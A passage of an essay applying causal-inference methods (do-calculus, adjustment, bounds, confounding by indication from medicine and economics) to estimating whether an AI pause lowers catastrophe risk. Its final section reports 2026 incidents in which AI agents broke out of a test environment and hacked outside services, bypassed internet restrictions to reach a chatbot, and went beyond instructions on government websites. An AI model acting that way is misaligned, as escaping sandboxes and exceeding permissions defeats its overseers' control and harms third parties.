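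P(danger, alarm, pause, catastrophe) = P(danger) × P(alarm | danger) × P(pause | alarm) × P(catastrophe | danger, pause)

Imposing a pause removes the factor that describes how pauses come about:

P(danger, alarm, catastrophe | do(pause)) = P(danger) × P(alarm | danger) × P(catastrophe | danger, pause)

This is the truncated factorisation, which also goes by the name of g-formula. Adding up the cases with a catastrophe, and remembering that harmless worlds contribute nothing, gives

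P(catastrophe | do(pause)) = 0.37 × 0.30 = 0.111

P(catastrophe | do(no pause)) = 0.37 × 0.50 = 0.185

These are the imposed figures from the first section, calculated this time from danger and without using the alarm.

We can also calculate how many catastrophes there would be if every world paused from just the observed catastrophes and the probability of a pause with and without an alarm. After an alarm, 60% of worlds pause, so each of those counts as 1/0.6 worlds. Without an alarm, 10% pause, so each counts as 1/0.1 = 10 worlds. The 540 catastrophes in paused worlds with an alarm and the 21 in paused worlds without one therefore become 540/0.6 + 21/0.1 = 900 + 210 = 1,110 out of 10,000.

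The calculation would fail if governments never paused without an alarm, because those 7,000 worlds would contain no pauses to scale up. The method requires every policy to have some chance of occurring in every group, a condition statisticians call positivity. Where that condition fails, an estimate of the risk under an imposed pause has to come from another source, such as an understanding of how pauses work.

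The truncated factorisation assumes modularity, meaning that setting one variable does not change the other factors. Wang and colleagues warn that this assumption may fail, because a treatment may change a patient's behaviour in ways the model leaves out. For a pause, modularity is the earlier assumption that an imposed pause works as well as one that arises by itself.

### The rules of the do-calculus

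The truncated factorisation requires a number for every factor, including those for things that nobody can observe. Pearl's do-calculus is a set of three rules for rewriting an expression that contains do(...) until, if possible, only ordinary conditional probabilities remain. *The Do-Calculus Revisited* (Pearl, 2012) uses y for the outcome, x for something already imposed, w for background information, and z for the variable that each rule deals with. Any of x, w and z can stand for several variables, and x and w may be empty.

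- Rule 1 drops an observation. P(y | do(x), z, w) = P(y | do(x), w), if x and w d-separate y from z in the diagram without the arrows into x.
- Rule 2 replaces an action with an observation. P(y | do(x), do(z), w) = P(y | do(x), z, w), if x and w d-separate y from z in the diagram without the arrows into x and the arrows out of z.
- Rule 3 drops an action. P(y | do(x), do(z), w) = P(y | do(x), w), if x and w d-separate y from z in the diagram without the arrows into x and the arrows into z. (If part of z affects something in w, the arrows into that part stay.)

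Rule 2 removes the arrows out of z, leaving only back-door paths between z and y. If those are blocked, seeing z and imposing z have the same implications for y. Rule 3 removes the arrows into z, so the only open paths from z run through its effects. If none of them reaches y, imposing z makes no difference to y.

To derive the adjustment formula, start by splitting the risk under an imposed pause according to whether there is an alarm. This step is ordinary probability:

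P(catastrophe | do(pause)) = Σ P(catastrophe | do(pause), alarm) × P(alarm | do(pause))

The sum runs over "alarm" and "no alarm". Both factors on the right still contain a do-operator.

Rule 3 removes do(pause) from the second factor. Without the arrow into the pause, the only path from pause to alarm is pause → catastrophe ← danger → alarm, and the collider at catastrophe blocks it. Imposing a pause therefore does not change how common alarms are, so P(alarm | do(pause)) = P(alarm).

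Rule 2 removes it from the first factor. Without the arrow out of the pause, the only path from pause to catastrophe is the back-door path, and the alarm blocks it. So P(catastrophe | do(pause), alarm) = P(catastrophe | pause, alarm). The result is

P(catastrophe | do(pause)) = Σ P(catastrophe | pause, alarm) × P(alarm)

For an imposed pause, this is the weighted average from the first section, 11.1%. For no pause, it is 0.50 × 0.30 + 0.05 × 0.70 = 18.5%.

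The calculation did not require Rule 1. Under that rule, for example, someone who already knows whether the systems are dangerous can ignore the alarm, because P(catastrophe | do(pause), danger, alarm) = P(catastrophe | do(pause), danger).

A fourth rule would not help with the standard problem, in which the diagram and the joint probabilities of all the observed variables are known. If no sequence of steps using the three rules removes the do-operator, then observations alone do not determine the effect. *Supplement to Causal Models*, by Hitchcock (2018), credits two independent proofs of this result, and *Pearl's Calculus of Intervention Is Complete* (2012) contains one of them.

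### Confounding that flatters a pause

Competent government could make a pause look better than it is. Suppose, for example, that a pause has no effect on the risk of catastrophe, and that the great powers cooperate on AI with probability 0.2. A pause follows with probability 0.5 if they cooperate and 0.05 if they do not. Cooperation also lowers the risk through measures such as shared safety standards and less of a race, so the risk is 5% with cooperation and 20% without.

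| | Worlds | Catastrophes | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation, pause | 1,000 | 50 | 5% |
| Cooperation, no pause | 1,000 | 50 | 5% |
| No cooperation, pause | 400 | 80 | 20% |
| No cooperation, no pause | 7,600 | 1,520 | 20% |

Catastrophe occurs in 130 of the 1,400 worlds with a pause (9.3%) and in 1,570 of the 8,600 without one (18.3%). The observed risk is about half as high with a pause, even though the pause does nothing to reduce it. The whole difference is due to cooperation between the great powers, which occurs in 71% of worlds with a pause and 12% of the others.

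Adjusting for cooperation gives 0.2 × 5% + 0.8 × 20% = 17.0% for an imposed pause, and the same for no pause.

The derivation is the same as above, with cooperation in place of alarm. The method therefore corrects the error in either direction, and the forecaster doesn't need to know the direction beforehand, though she does have to think of the confounder. Real pauses probably depend on both alarm and cooperation, whose biases partly cancel. I don't expect them to cancel exactly, and an observed figure doesn't show which is larger.

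### When developers know more than the public

The diagram so far assumes that danger leads to a pause only through a public alarm. AI developers test their own systems, however, and may halt work because of results that they never publish. That adds a path which does not pass through the alarm:

pause ← private tests ← danger → catastrophe.

Adjusting for the alarm leaves this path open, and the resulting error can be large. A variant of the alarm example keeps all its causal facts, including the 3,700 dangerous worlds, the risks of 50% and 30%, and the 700 pauses in worlds without an alarm. The only change is which of those worlds pause. The 700 pauses originally fell at random, so 70 were in dangerous worlds. Now private tests prompt many of them, and 420 are in dangerous worlds.

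| Worlds without an alarm | Worlds | Dangerous | Catastrophes | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | 700 | 420 | 126 | 18% |
| No pause | 6,300 | 280 | 140 | 2.2% |

A forecaster who adjusts for the alarm now gets 0.3 × 30% + 0.7 × 18% = 21.6% for an imposed pause and 0.3 × 50% + 0.7 × 2.2% = 16.6% for no pause. She concludes that pausing raises the risk. The true figures are still 11.1% and 18.5%, because the effect of a pause has not changed.

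If the test results were available, she could adjust for them along with the alarm. Outsiders usually don't have the results, and careful analysis of the public record can't replace them.

### Bounds

Pearl (2013) notes in *A Probabilistic Calculus of Actions* that when we cannot calculate an effect exactly, we can still calculate strict upper and lower limits for it from the observed figures.

A forecaster who knows nothing about why pauses happen can only bound the risk from the original table. If a pause were imposed on all 10,000 worlds, the 2,500 that pause anyway would still have 561 catastrophes. The other 7,500 could have anywhere from 0 to 7,500, so the total would be between 561 and 8,061 and the risk between 5.6% and 80.6%. If pauses were forbidden, the 7,500 worlds without a pause would still have 915 catastrophes and the other 2,500 could have anywhere from 0 to 2,500, so the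 risk would be between 9.2% and 34.2%.

These limits assume only that an imposed pause works like an observed one in worlds that would have paused anyway. They are too wide to settle whether a pause helps, because the range for the difference between the two risks is always 100 percentage points wide and includes zero.

Modest assumptions narrow the limits considerably. Suppose the forecaster believes that the worlds where a pause happens are at least as dangerous as the others would be under the same policy. Then the other worlds would have a risk of at most 22.4% if a pause were imposed on them, so the range for an imposed pause shrinks to 5.6%–22.4%, and the range for no pause to 12.2%–34.2%. If she believes instead that a pause never raises the risk, then the risk is at most 14.8%, her overall P(doom), if a pause is imposed, and at least 14.8% if pauses are forbidden. Critics of a pause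 dispute this second belief.

### The front-door criterion

Sometimes an effect can be calculated exactly even though the confounder is hidden. Pearl, Glymour and Jewell illustrate this with smoking. The tobacco industry once suggested that a gene, which nobody could measure, might cause both nicotine cravings and lung cancer. If so, the correlation between smoking and cancer would not show that smoking was harmful. But if smoking causes cancer only by leaving tar in the lungs, researchers can measure the tar, estimate how smoking affects it and how it affects cancer, and combine the two estimates to get the effect of smoking on cancer.

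For a pause, safeguards could play the part of tar. Imagine a forecaster who knows nothing of alarms, tests or danger, and knows only how often pauses, finished safeguards and catastrophes go together. With the numbers from the mediator example, she sees these risks:

| | Pause | No pause |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards ready | 7.5% | 2.4% |
| Safeguards not ready | 44.9% | 14.6% |

She first works out what safeguards do. The only back-door path from safeguards to catastrophe runs through the pause, so she adjusts for the pause, which happens in a quarter of worlds. The risk is 0.25 × 7.5% + 0.75 × 2.4% = 3.7% if someone guarantees safeguards, and 22.2% if someone prevents them. She then asks how a pause changes the chance of having safeguards. It raises it from 20% to 60%, and no adjustment is needed here, because in this model nothing else connects pauses with safeguards. Combining the steps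 gives

P(catastrophe | do(pause)) = 0.6 × 3.7% + 0.4 × 22.2% = 11.1%

P(catastrophe | do(no pause)) = 0.2 × 3.7% + 0.8 × 22.2% = 18.5%

She has recovered the right figures without knowing about the alarm. The answer would be the same if developers were pausing because of private tests.

Pearl, Glymour and Jewell state three conditions for this front-door method, and a real pause probably fails all of them:

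- The mediator must intercept every route by which the policy affects the outcome. A pause would do more than give researchers time to finish safeguards. It might let governments write laws, or hand the lead to less careful developers elsewhere.
- There must be no back-door path from the policy to the mediator. But the alarm that prompts a pause would probably also bring money and talent into safety research, with or without the pause.
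- The policy must block every back-door path from the mediator to the outcome. But the most dangerous systems may also be the hardest to build safeguards for, so danger would affect safeguards directly.

Adding more mediators would help cover the missing routes, but each new one would also have to meet the other two conditions.

### When the inputs are one person's credences

Researchers often apply these methods to data, but nobody has data on 10,000 worlds, so the probabilities in the alarm example are credences (one person's degrees of belief).

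In statistics, an effect is identifiable if the assumptions and the observed probabilities together fix its value. Pearl's *The Do-Calculus Revisited* defines this formally as the condition that any two models that satisfy the assumptions and have the same observed probabilities also give the same effect. We can apply this definition to a forecaster by replacing the observed probabilities with her stated credences. Her interventional probability is then identifiable if those credences and her diagram together determine a single value for it.

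Three commonly published numbers, the chance of a pause, the risk given a pause and the risk given no pause, do not determine the effect of a pause. Suppose two forecasters both publish 25%, 22.4% and 12.2% for these. The first holds the beliefs in the alarm example. The second has the same views about alarms and when they lead to pauses, but thinks that pauses are useless and that the risk is about 28% after an alarm and about 9% otherwise. The first puts the risk under an imposed pause at 11.1%, while the second puts it at 14.8% with or without a pause. Readers therefore need more than these three numbers to tell whether either forecaster favours a pause.

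Pearl wanted the calculus in *A Probabilistic Calculus of Actions* to handle cases similar to this one, in which a person has supplied only some of the probabilities, perhaps for lack of patience or knowledge, or because a variable such as "attitude" is too hypothetical to put numbers on.

A forecaster can have credences about things she cannot measure, such as what developers' private tests show, so an unmeasured confounder is less of an obstacle for her than for a statistician. If she can estimate the probability of danger, and the risk in a dangerous world with and without a pause, she can adjust for danger directly, as in 0.37 × 0.30.

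However, the result is only as accurate as her opinions. With data, identification means that a large enough sample would reveal the true effect if the diagram is right, but with credences it means only that she would contradict herself by giving any other figure. Her inputs may already reflect her view of the effect, since nobody has watched a series of pauses after alarms, and she has presumably thought about what a pause would do when she says that the risk is 30% with a pause and 50% without. Adjustment then adds little to her view of the effect within each group, but it stops her from weighting the groups wrongly, and drawing the diagram makes her state what she thinks leads to pauses.

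The three rules may also be insufficient when only some credences are stated. The proofs that they suffice assume complete joint probabilities for the observed variables, or certain other regular kinds of input. *On the Incompleteness of do-calculus for Universal Identifiability* (Kivva, Novik and Kiyavash, 2026) shows that the rules can be insufficient when the inputs are an arbitrary collection of partial distributions.

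Their counterexample has four observed variables. A hidden cause influences X and Z, X influences W, and Z influences T. Suppose we know the joint probabilities of X with Z, X with T, and Z with W, and want those of W with T. The known probabilities determine the answer, but no sequence of do-calculus rules and ordinary probability steps leads to it. We can find it by solving a set of linear equations that may have many solutions, any of which gives the right answer. The question involves no intervention, so the gap can affect evidential probabilities too.

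If a forecaster has stated only a few credences and the rules do not yield an interventional figure, her credences may still determine one. A more reliable test than applying the rules is to search all the complete models that fit her diagram and stated credences for the lowest and highest risk under an imposed pause. If the two are equal, she is committed to that figure. Otherwise she is committed only to a range, and narrowing it requires asking her for another credence.

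## Confounding by indication in medicine as a model

Medical researchers can sometimes check their adjusted estimates, whereas a forecaster who adjusts her own credences cannot. They estimate a treatment's effect from hospital records, and later someone tests the same treatment in a randomised trial. Comparing the two results shows how wrong an estimate can be when it ignores why patients received the treatment, and how much adjusting for those reasons reduces the error.

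### Treatments that go to the sickest

In the United Kingdom between 2000 and 2002, 17.2 women died for every 100,000 caesarean deliveries, compared with 4.8 for every 100,000 vaginal deliveries. But surgeons perform many caesareans because the mother is already in danger. When an official enquiry reviewed the deaths one by one, it found that in most cases a serious complication had made the operation necessary. One woman's blood pressure had reached 220/120 before the surgery, and the illness that led to the operation also caused her death from a brain haemorrhage afterwards.

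This is confounding by indication, the bias that arises when doctors give a treatment because of signs that the patient is already at higher risk. (An indication is a reason to treat.) It arises even when doctors choose well because, as *Confounding and indication for treatment in evaluation of drug treatment for hypertension* points out, a sensible doctor gives priority to the patients who need treatment most. The treatment will look worse in the records as doctors get better at spotting those patients.

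The phrase "confounding by indication" was in use by 1980, when it appeared in Greenland and Neutra's *Control of confounding in the assessment of medical technology*. Three years later the epidemiologist Olli Miettinen explained why a drug's intended effect is harder to study than its side effects. Side effects usually have little to do with the reason for prescribing the drug. People with severe infections, for example, are no more prone to penicillin allergy than people with mild ones, so researchers can compare their allergic reactions fairly. But doctors choose patients by their risk of the very outcome that the treatment should prevent, which biases comparisons of that outcome. Miettinen thought that researchers usually could not remove this bias without randomisation, because the indication is too complex and subtle to write down. The effect of a pause on the risk of catastrophe is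 an intended effect in this sense.

Other epidemiologists have used the term more loosely, applying it to selection bias, to the severity of a disease, and to cases where a treatment for an early symptom seems to cause the disease. Salas, Hofman and Stricker collected examples of the varying usage in 1999. The problem is common. *Bias in pharmacoepidemiologic studies using secondary health care databases* reviewed 117 articles, 38 of which mention confounding by indication, more than any other specific form of confounding.

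### The right heart catheter

A right heart catheter, or pulmonary artery catheter, is a thin tube that doctors pass through a vein and the right side of the heart to measure pressure and blood flow. American hospitals were using about a million a year when Shah, Hasselblad and colleagues reviewed the evidence for them in *Impact of the Pulmonary Artery Catheter in Critically Ill Patients* (2005).

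Connors, Speroff and colleagues (1996), in *The effectiveness of right heart catheterization in the initial care*, studied 5,735 critically ill adults at five American teaching hospitals, comparing those who had a catheter during their first 24 hours in intensive care with those who did not. The 2,184 patients with a catheter were sicker to begin with. *So Many Choices* (Keele and Grieve, 2025), a later analysis of the same data, reports that 32% of them had multiple organ failure with sepsis, compared with 15% of the others.

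To allow for this, Connors and colleagues used what they knew about each patient to estimate the probability that the patient would get a catheter (the propensity score). They then matched patients who had a catheter with patients who had similar scores but no catheter. Even after matching, the odds of dying within 30 days were 24% higher with a catheter (95% confidence interval 3% to 49%). They found no group of patients whom the catheter seemed to help, and called for doctors to reconsider a randomised trial.

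An earlier trial, *A Randomized Control Trial of Right-Heart Catheterization in Critically Ill Patients*, managed to randomise only 33 of 148 potentially eligible patients. Doctors kept 52 others out because they believed withholding the catheter would be unethical.

*Assessment of the clinical effectiveness of pulmonary artery catheters* (2005) reported PAC-Man, a later and much larger British trial that randomised 1,041 patients in 65 intensive care units. Their doctors already thought they should have a catheter, as The Bottom Line's *PAC-MAN* notes, so every patient had the indication and chance decided who got the treatment. Of those assigned a catheter, 68% died, compared with 66% of the rest. Shah and colleagues pooled thirteen trials with 5,051 patients and estimated that the odds of death were 4% higher with a catheter, with an interval from 10% lower to 20% higher. The trials showed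 neither the benefit that doctors had expected nor the clear harm found in the 1996 study.

The size of the original bias is easiest to see in Sekhon and Grieve (2009), *A Nonparametric Matching Method for Covariate Adjustment with Application to Economic Evaluation*. They compared deaths in several ways between 1,052 British patients with a catheter and 31,447 without, all of whom met the PAC-Man entry criteria but were not in the trial.

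| Comparison | Odds ratio for death with a catheter | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Records, no adjustment | 3.51 | 3.09–3.97 |
| Records, propensity score matching | 1.22 | 1.03–1.45 |
| Records, genetic matching | 1.09 | 0.91–1.29 |
| PAC-Man trial | 1.13 | 0.87–1.47 |

(An odds ratio of 1 means no difference. Genetic matching uses a search algorithm to find the matches that make the two groups most alike.)

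Taken at face value, the raw records imply that the catheter more than tripled the odds of death. Adjustment removed most of that error. Sekhon and Grieve prefer genetic matching, partly because its result is close to the trial's, but the trial was too small to show whether that method is better, since 1.22 also lies well inside the trial's interval.

### Hormone therapy

The bias runs the other way when healthier people are more likely to take a treatment. The Nurses' Health Study has followed a large group of American nurses since 1976. Its researchers found that women taking hormones after menopause had roughly 40% less coronary heart disease than women who had never taken them, even after adjustment for known risk factors. Other observational studies also found less heart disease among hormone users, and many doctors came to believe that hormones protected the heart.

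The Women's Health Initiative, a US government research programme, then tested this by giving 16,608 women aged 50 to 79 either oestrogen with progestin or a placebo. The researchers stopped the trial in 2002, after an average of 5.2 years, because the harms outweighed the benefits. The rate of coronary heart disease was 29% higher with the hormones (interval 2% to 63%).

Women who chose hormones tended to be richer, better educated and leaner than women who did not, and they saw doctors more often. There had been a warning sign in at least one observational study, where hormone users were also less likely to die from accidents or violence, which hormones can hardly prevent. Epidemiologists now deliberately look for effects on outcomes that the treatment could hardly change, and they call these outcomes negative controls.

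A forecaster can run the same check on herself. Suppose she gives a low risk of catastrophe in worlds with a pause. She can ask whether she also expects those worlds to handle an influenza outbreak better than average. If she does, her estimate is probably low partly because those worlds have competent governments, and not only because of the pause.

Healthier users explain only part of the disagreement. In 2008 Miguel Hernán and colleagues reanalysed the Nurses' Health Study as if it had been a trial, comparing women who had just started hormones with women who had not. Most of the apparent protection disappeared. Over the whole follow-up the rate of coronary heart disease was only 4% lower among women who started, and in the first two years it was 42% higher, though both differences could have been chance. The older comparison had looked at current users, many of whom had taken hormones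 for years, so it left out women who had a heart attack soon after starting and then stopped.

Forecasts can contain the same mistake. "The risk in 2040, given that a pause has been in force for ten years" leaves out every pause that collapsed early and every catastrophe that happened during a pause. Counting outcomes from the start of the pause avoids this.

### How the remedies fall short

Randomisation removes the link between the patient's condition and the treatment, as the do-operator does in a causal model. But doctors who are sure that a treatment works will not let it be assigned at random, as the 52 excluded patients show. Trials can also be too small. The PAC-Man researchers calculated that they needed 1,281 patients to be reasonably sure of detecting a change of ten percentage points in mortality. They enrolled 1,041, so the trial could not reliably detect a benefit or harm of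 two or three points.

A trial also tests a treatment together with whatever doctors do next. The catheter only takes measurements, and Shah and colleagues found that doctors who had those measurements were more likely to give drugs that stimulate the heart or widen the blood vessels. They suggest that the catheter may have made no difference because there was no effective treatment to combine with it. A pause has a similar weakness, because its effect depends on what people do with the time it gives them.

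If randomisation is impossible, researchers can compare patients with the same indication. This works well when the indication is a simple yes or no. For example, an Rh-negative mother needs an injection of antibodies if her baby is Rh-positive. All such mothers need it equally, so it is fair to compare those who miss it with those who get it.

Researchers can also compare two treatments for the same condition. In the late 1980s, studies linked fenoterol, an asthma drug, to deaths from asthma. Walter Spitzer and colleagues then found that deaths rose with dose in much the same way for albuterol, a similar drug, and many doctors concluded that heavy use of either drug was a sign of severe asthma. Comparing the drugs cannot rule out a harm they share. Likewise, comparing a pause with another response to the same alarm, such as compulsory safety audits, could show which works better but not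 whether either works.

Most indications vary in severity, and so do alarms. Adjusting for the alarm gives the right answer in the alarm example because the example treats the alarm as a yes or no. Suppose instead that half of the 3,000 worlds with an alarm have a severe one and half a mild one. A pause still cuts the risk by two fifths, from 70% to 42% after a severe alarm and from 30% to 18% after a mild one. These figures average out to the earlier 50% and 30%. A pause still follows 60% of alarms overall, but it follows 90% of severe alarms and 30% of mild ones.

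| Worlds with an alarm | Worlds | Catastrophes | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe, pause | 1,350 | 567 | 42% |
| Severe, no pause | 150 | 105 | 70% |
| Mild, pause | 450 | 81 | 18% |
| Mild, no pause | 1,050 | 315 | 30% |

A forecaster who notes only whether there was an alarm will find 648 catastrophes in 1,800 worlds with a pause (36%) and 420 in 1,200 worlds without one (35%), and will conclude that pausing after an alarm is useless. Epidemiologists call this residual confounding, the confounding that remains because the adjustment was too coarse.

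Propensity scores do not solve this, because they summarise only recorded characteristics and so leave out any severity that no one wrote down. They are useful when there are dozens of characteristics to adjust for and too few patients who match on all of them. Researchers also cannot tell from the data that something is missing. Vandenbroucke, in *The history of confounding*, describes reasoning about confounding as almost entirely an a priori process that researchers have to impose on the data.

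Even with rich records, the estimate depends on the method of adjustment. Keele and Grieve applied several methods to the 1996 catheter data and compared the results with a benchmark from a randomised trial, in which the catheter raised mortality by 2.7 percentage points. Ordinary regression gave 6.3 points, and one form of matching gave 8.3. A random forest, a machine-learning method that can detect complicated interactions between patients' characteristics, gave 2.6. The lowest estimate, 1.7, came from reweighting the patients and then adjusting for interactions that a random forest had found.

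Keele and Grieve assume that the records contain every relevant confounder, so they attribute the larger estimates to badly specified models. That may be right, but a hidden confounder could produce the same pattern, and agreement with the trial could be partly luck. The trial also allowed them to say which estimate was best. With the records alone, an analyst would have had estimates between 1.7 and 8.3 and no external check on them.

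In target trial emulation, a more recent approach, researchers first describe the randomised trial they would ideally run, including who could enter, what the treatment is and when follow-up starts, and then analyse existing data to mimic it as closely as possible. *Are Target Trial Emulations the Gold Standard for Observational Studies* (Pearce, 2023) traces the idea to the view that other studies should copy the randomised trial. Hernán's reanalysis of the nurses' data shows that emulation can fix errors in timing and in the choice of comparison group. It cannot supply the randomisation, so if doctors chose patients for reasons that nobody recorded, the emulated trial has the same bias as the data.

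Researchers who suspect a hidden confounder can estimate how strong it would have to be to change their conclusion. Connors and colleagues calculated that a catheter that really helped would look harmful only if a missing factor made both death and catheter use six times as likely. The later trials did not contradict this, since they found no benefit. But a much weaker factor could make a useless catheter look harmful. If every patient with a catheter had a hidden condition that doubled the risk of death, and half of the other patients had it too, a useless catheter would appear to raise the risk of death by a third.

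A confounder with a sixfold effect is also more plausible for AI pauses than for intensive care. Many intensive care patients die whatever doctors do, so few hidden conditions can multiply the risk of death by six. The risk of an AI catastrophe can vary much more, because it may be close to zero if the systems are harmless. In the alarm example, an alarm makes a pause six times as likely and a catastrophe ten times as likely. Confounding that strong would be implausible in intensive care, but it may not be extreme for AI.

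### The price puzzle

*Defining Confounding by Indication* notes that economists usually speak of "endogeneity" or "omitted variable bias" where epidemiologists speak of confounding by indication. The best-known case in economics resembles a pause more closely than any medical case does, because it involves a public authority acting on a forecast.

Central banks raise interest rates to bring inflation down. In 1992 Christopher Sims showed that in statistical models of several large economies, prices tended to rise for some time after interest rates did. Martin Eichenbaum named this the price puzzle. Sims suggested that central banks have information about future inflation that the models leave out. They raise rates when they expect prices to climb, prices then climb somewhat, and in the models the rate rise appears to be the cause.

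Christina and David Romer tested this explanation in 2004. They used the records of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, to work out how much its policymakers had meant to change the interest rate at each meeting from 1969 to 1996. They then ran a regression to estimate how much of each intended change was a response to the forecasts of inflation, output and unemployment that the bank's staff had prepared before the meeting. They subtracted that part and treated the rest as close to random.

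With this measure the puzzle largely disappeared. After a rise of one percentage point, prices hardly moved for almost two years and then fell. After four years they were nearly 6% lower than they would otherwise have been.

The correction works only if the staff forecasts contain nearly everything that policymakers knew about future inflation. Economists who repeated the exercise with data from later decades have sometimes found the puzzle again, so either something is still missing from the forecasts or too little of each decision was left unexplained by them to measure its effect. If a central bank always responded to its forecasts in exactly the same way, no part of its decisions would be left unexplained.

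The Romers could do this because the Federal Reserve publishes its staff forecasts after about five years. The AI developers' equivalent is the private tests in the previous section's variant, but no rule makes developers publish them. Abaluck's proposal for automated insider forecasts would create something like the Federal Reserve's record if somebody kept the forecasts and eventually released them. Anyone judging a pause could then see how alarming the situation had looked to insiders.

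### From patients to pauses

The three cases have the same structure.

| | Intensive care | Monetary policy | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underlying condition | Severity of the illness | Pressure on prices | Danger of the systems |
| Indication | The doctor's assessment | The central bank's forecast | Alarm |
| Treatment | Catheter | Rise in interest rates | Pause |
| Outcome | Death | Inflation | Catastrophe |

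In each column the underlying condition also affects the outcome directly, so a raw comparison makes the treatment look worse than it is. The bias runs the other way in the hormone studies, where the treatment looks better than it is, as a pause does when well-run governments adopt it.

The analogy is good enough to show what kind of mistake to look for. It is less helpful for correcting the mistake, because the methods medicine uses to correct it rely on data that nobody has for pauses.

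Medical researchers can study thousands of patients, but there is only one world to study. Treating each country as a patient doesn't help much. Keele and Grieve assume, among other things, that one patient's treatment does not affect another patient's outcome. A halt in one country could easily break this assumption by sending researchers and investment to another. If an AI catastrophe kills everyone, countries that paused have the same outcome as those that did not.

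Nobody has observed an AI catastrophe either, with or without a pause, so nobody can calculate a raw death rate, let alone adjust it. Researchers could count smaller events, such as serious incidents in the year after a company halts its work, and those data would have confounding by indication. But an intervention that reduces incidents may do little about extinction, much as a drug can improve a patient's test results without making the patient live longer.

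A pause also changes how later alarms, or their absence, should be interpreted, because systems that nobody builds cannot fail a safety test. In the alarm example, 3,700 of the 10,000 worlds are dangerous, and 3,000 of those have an alarm. Suppose a pause begins before any alarm has happened, and half of the alarms never come because development has stopped. Then 8,500 worlds have no alarm, and 2,200 of them, or 26%, are dangerous. A policymaker who still assumes that 10% of worlds without an alarm are dangerous will think the situation is fairly safe, and may end the pause too early. A pause could also produce more alarms, if researchers use it to test existing systems more thoroughly and find more problems.

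The last difference is that a forecaster's probabilities are judgements. The bias in the hospital records came from how doctors had chosen their patients, whatever the analyst believed. A forecaster introduces the bias herself when she pictures the sort of world in which a pause happens, and she can avoid it by picturing an imposed pause instead. But no trial will ever correct her if she is wrong about what a pause does. Her 30% and 50% have much the same standing as the opinion of the experienced doctors who thought it unethical to withhold the catheter. Thirteen trials failed to find the benefit those doctors were sure of.

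## Saying exactly which pause is imposed

The hospitals in the catheter trials all used roughly the same device, whereas pauses vary far more. A two-week halt to part of one company's training is a pause, and so is a twenty-year ban by governments on all large training runs, but nobody would expect the two to have the same effect on the risk of catastrophe. P(catastrophe | do(pause)) therefore has no definite value until someone specifies who halts what, for how long, how the halt is enforced and how it ends.

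### Several treatments under one name

The alarm example has so far treated the pause as one fixed measure. Suppose instead that, with or without an alarm, 40% of its pauses are brief halts by companies and 60% are treaties. In a dangerous world the risk is 50% without a pause, 45% with a brief halt and 20% with a treaty. The average over all pauses is 0.4 × 45% + 0.6 × 20% = 30%, as before, so the earlier figures still hold. Since 37% of worlds are dangerous, imposing each policy everywhere gives these risks:

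| Imposed on every world | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| No pause | 18.5% |
| Brief halt | 16.7% |
| Treaty | 7.4% |
| Brief halts and treaties, mixed 40 to 60 | 11.1% |

The 11.1% is the risk under a policy of choosing between the two kinds of pause at random in those proportions, which no government will adopt. It also depends on how common the forecaster thinks each kind is. If she reads about the short company halts of 2026 and decides that 90% of pauses would be of that kind, her figure for an imposed pause rises to 15.7%, although she has not changed her mind about what either kind does.

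Epidemiologists call the assumption at stake consistency. If A is the treatment a patient received, Y is what happened to the patient, and Yᵃ is what would have happened if someone had imposed treatment a, then consistency means that

Yᵃ = Y whenever A = a.

The bounds on the effect of a pause depend on this equation because they include the 561 catastrophes in worlds that pause anyway. The equation fails when a single label, such as "pause", covers treatments with different effects. For example, if a world paused by treaty, we can't infer from its outcome what a two-week halt would have done there.

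In *Does obesity shorten life?* (2008), Miguel Hernán and Sarah Taubman asked what it would mean to estimate the effect of obesity on mortality. People can lose weight by exercising, eating less, having surgery or taking up smoking, and these affect lifespan differently. Hernán's *Does water kill?* (2016) uses the London cholera outbreak of 1854, when a drink of water could be harmless or fatal depending on which pump it came from and when. He argues that researchers should keep specifying the treatment, but only until experts can think of no remaining difference that would matter to the outcome. For a pause, that means specifying how many countries take part, which surely matters, but probably not the day of the week on which it starts.

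Tyler VanderWeele and Hernán showed in 2013 that when a treatment has several versions, an adjusted estimate gives the average outcome if each patient received a version at random, in the proportions found among treated patients with the same values of the confounders. The 11.1% is an average of this kind. The result also requires that nothing unmeasured influences both the choice of version and the outcome. Pauses may well violate that condition, because graver alarms probably lead to longer and wider halts. Treaties would then look less effective relative to brief halts than they really are, which is confounding by indication again, this time between two versions of the treatment.

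Pearl disagrees with Hernán about how precisely an intervention must be specified. In a 2018 reply on obesity, he argued that the effect of a variable has a definite meaning within a causal model, even if nobody can say how to change the variable in practice. The alarm example seems to support him, since it gave 11.1% without describing the pause. But that figure was calculated from stipulated values of 30% and 3%. A forecaster who has to supply her own values must picture a particular pause, and two forecasters who picture different ones will disagree without knowing why.

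### What companies halted in 2026

In 2026 OpenAI twice stopped training its most capable models after an incident, and Anthropic stopped part of its training once.

OpenAI's first halt followed the attack in July, when its agents broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services. OpenAI immediately stopped running its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet, then decided workload by workload what could restart. It also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. In its 18 August announcement, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said it was also slowing down because of early evidence that Astra, an upcoming model, might have reached OpenAI's "Critical"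 level of hacking ability. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that smaller training runs, evaluations and work on customer products continued meanwhile.

"Two weeks" describes only part of this halt. OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August, by which time it had put new safety and security requirements in place. On 1 September it was still holding back some smaller experimental runs, as it explained in *Path to Astra* (2026).

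The second halt followed an incident on 20 September, when an agent that was supposed to have no live internet access found during a training run that it could reach a public chatbot through the system that looks up web addresses. It asked a test question about France, got the right answer, and sent 18 more questions. OpenAI stopped the run by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer had acknowledged the alert, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. OpenAI then extended the halt to all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models.

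This halt ended on 1 October. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* repeats OpenAI's figure of 11 days, which is the time from the incident to the end of the halt. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, dates the wider halt to Friday 25 September, so it lasted about six days. Condon also places the decision a few hours after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal websites during the summer, so the accounts also differ on what triggered the halt.

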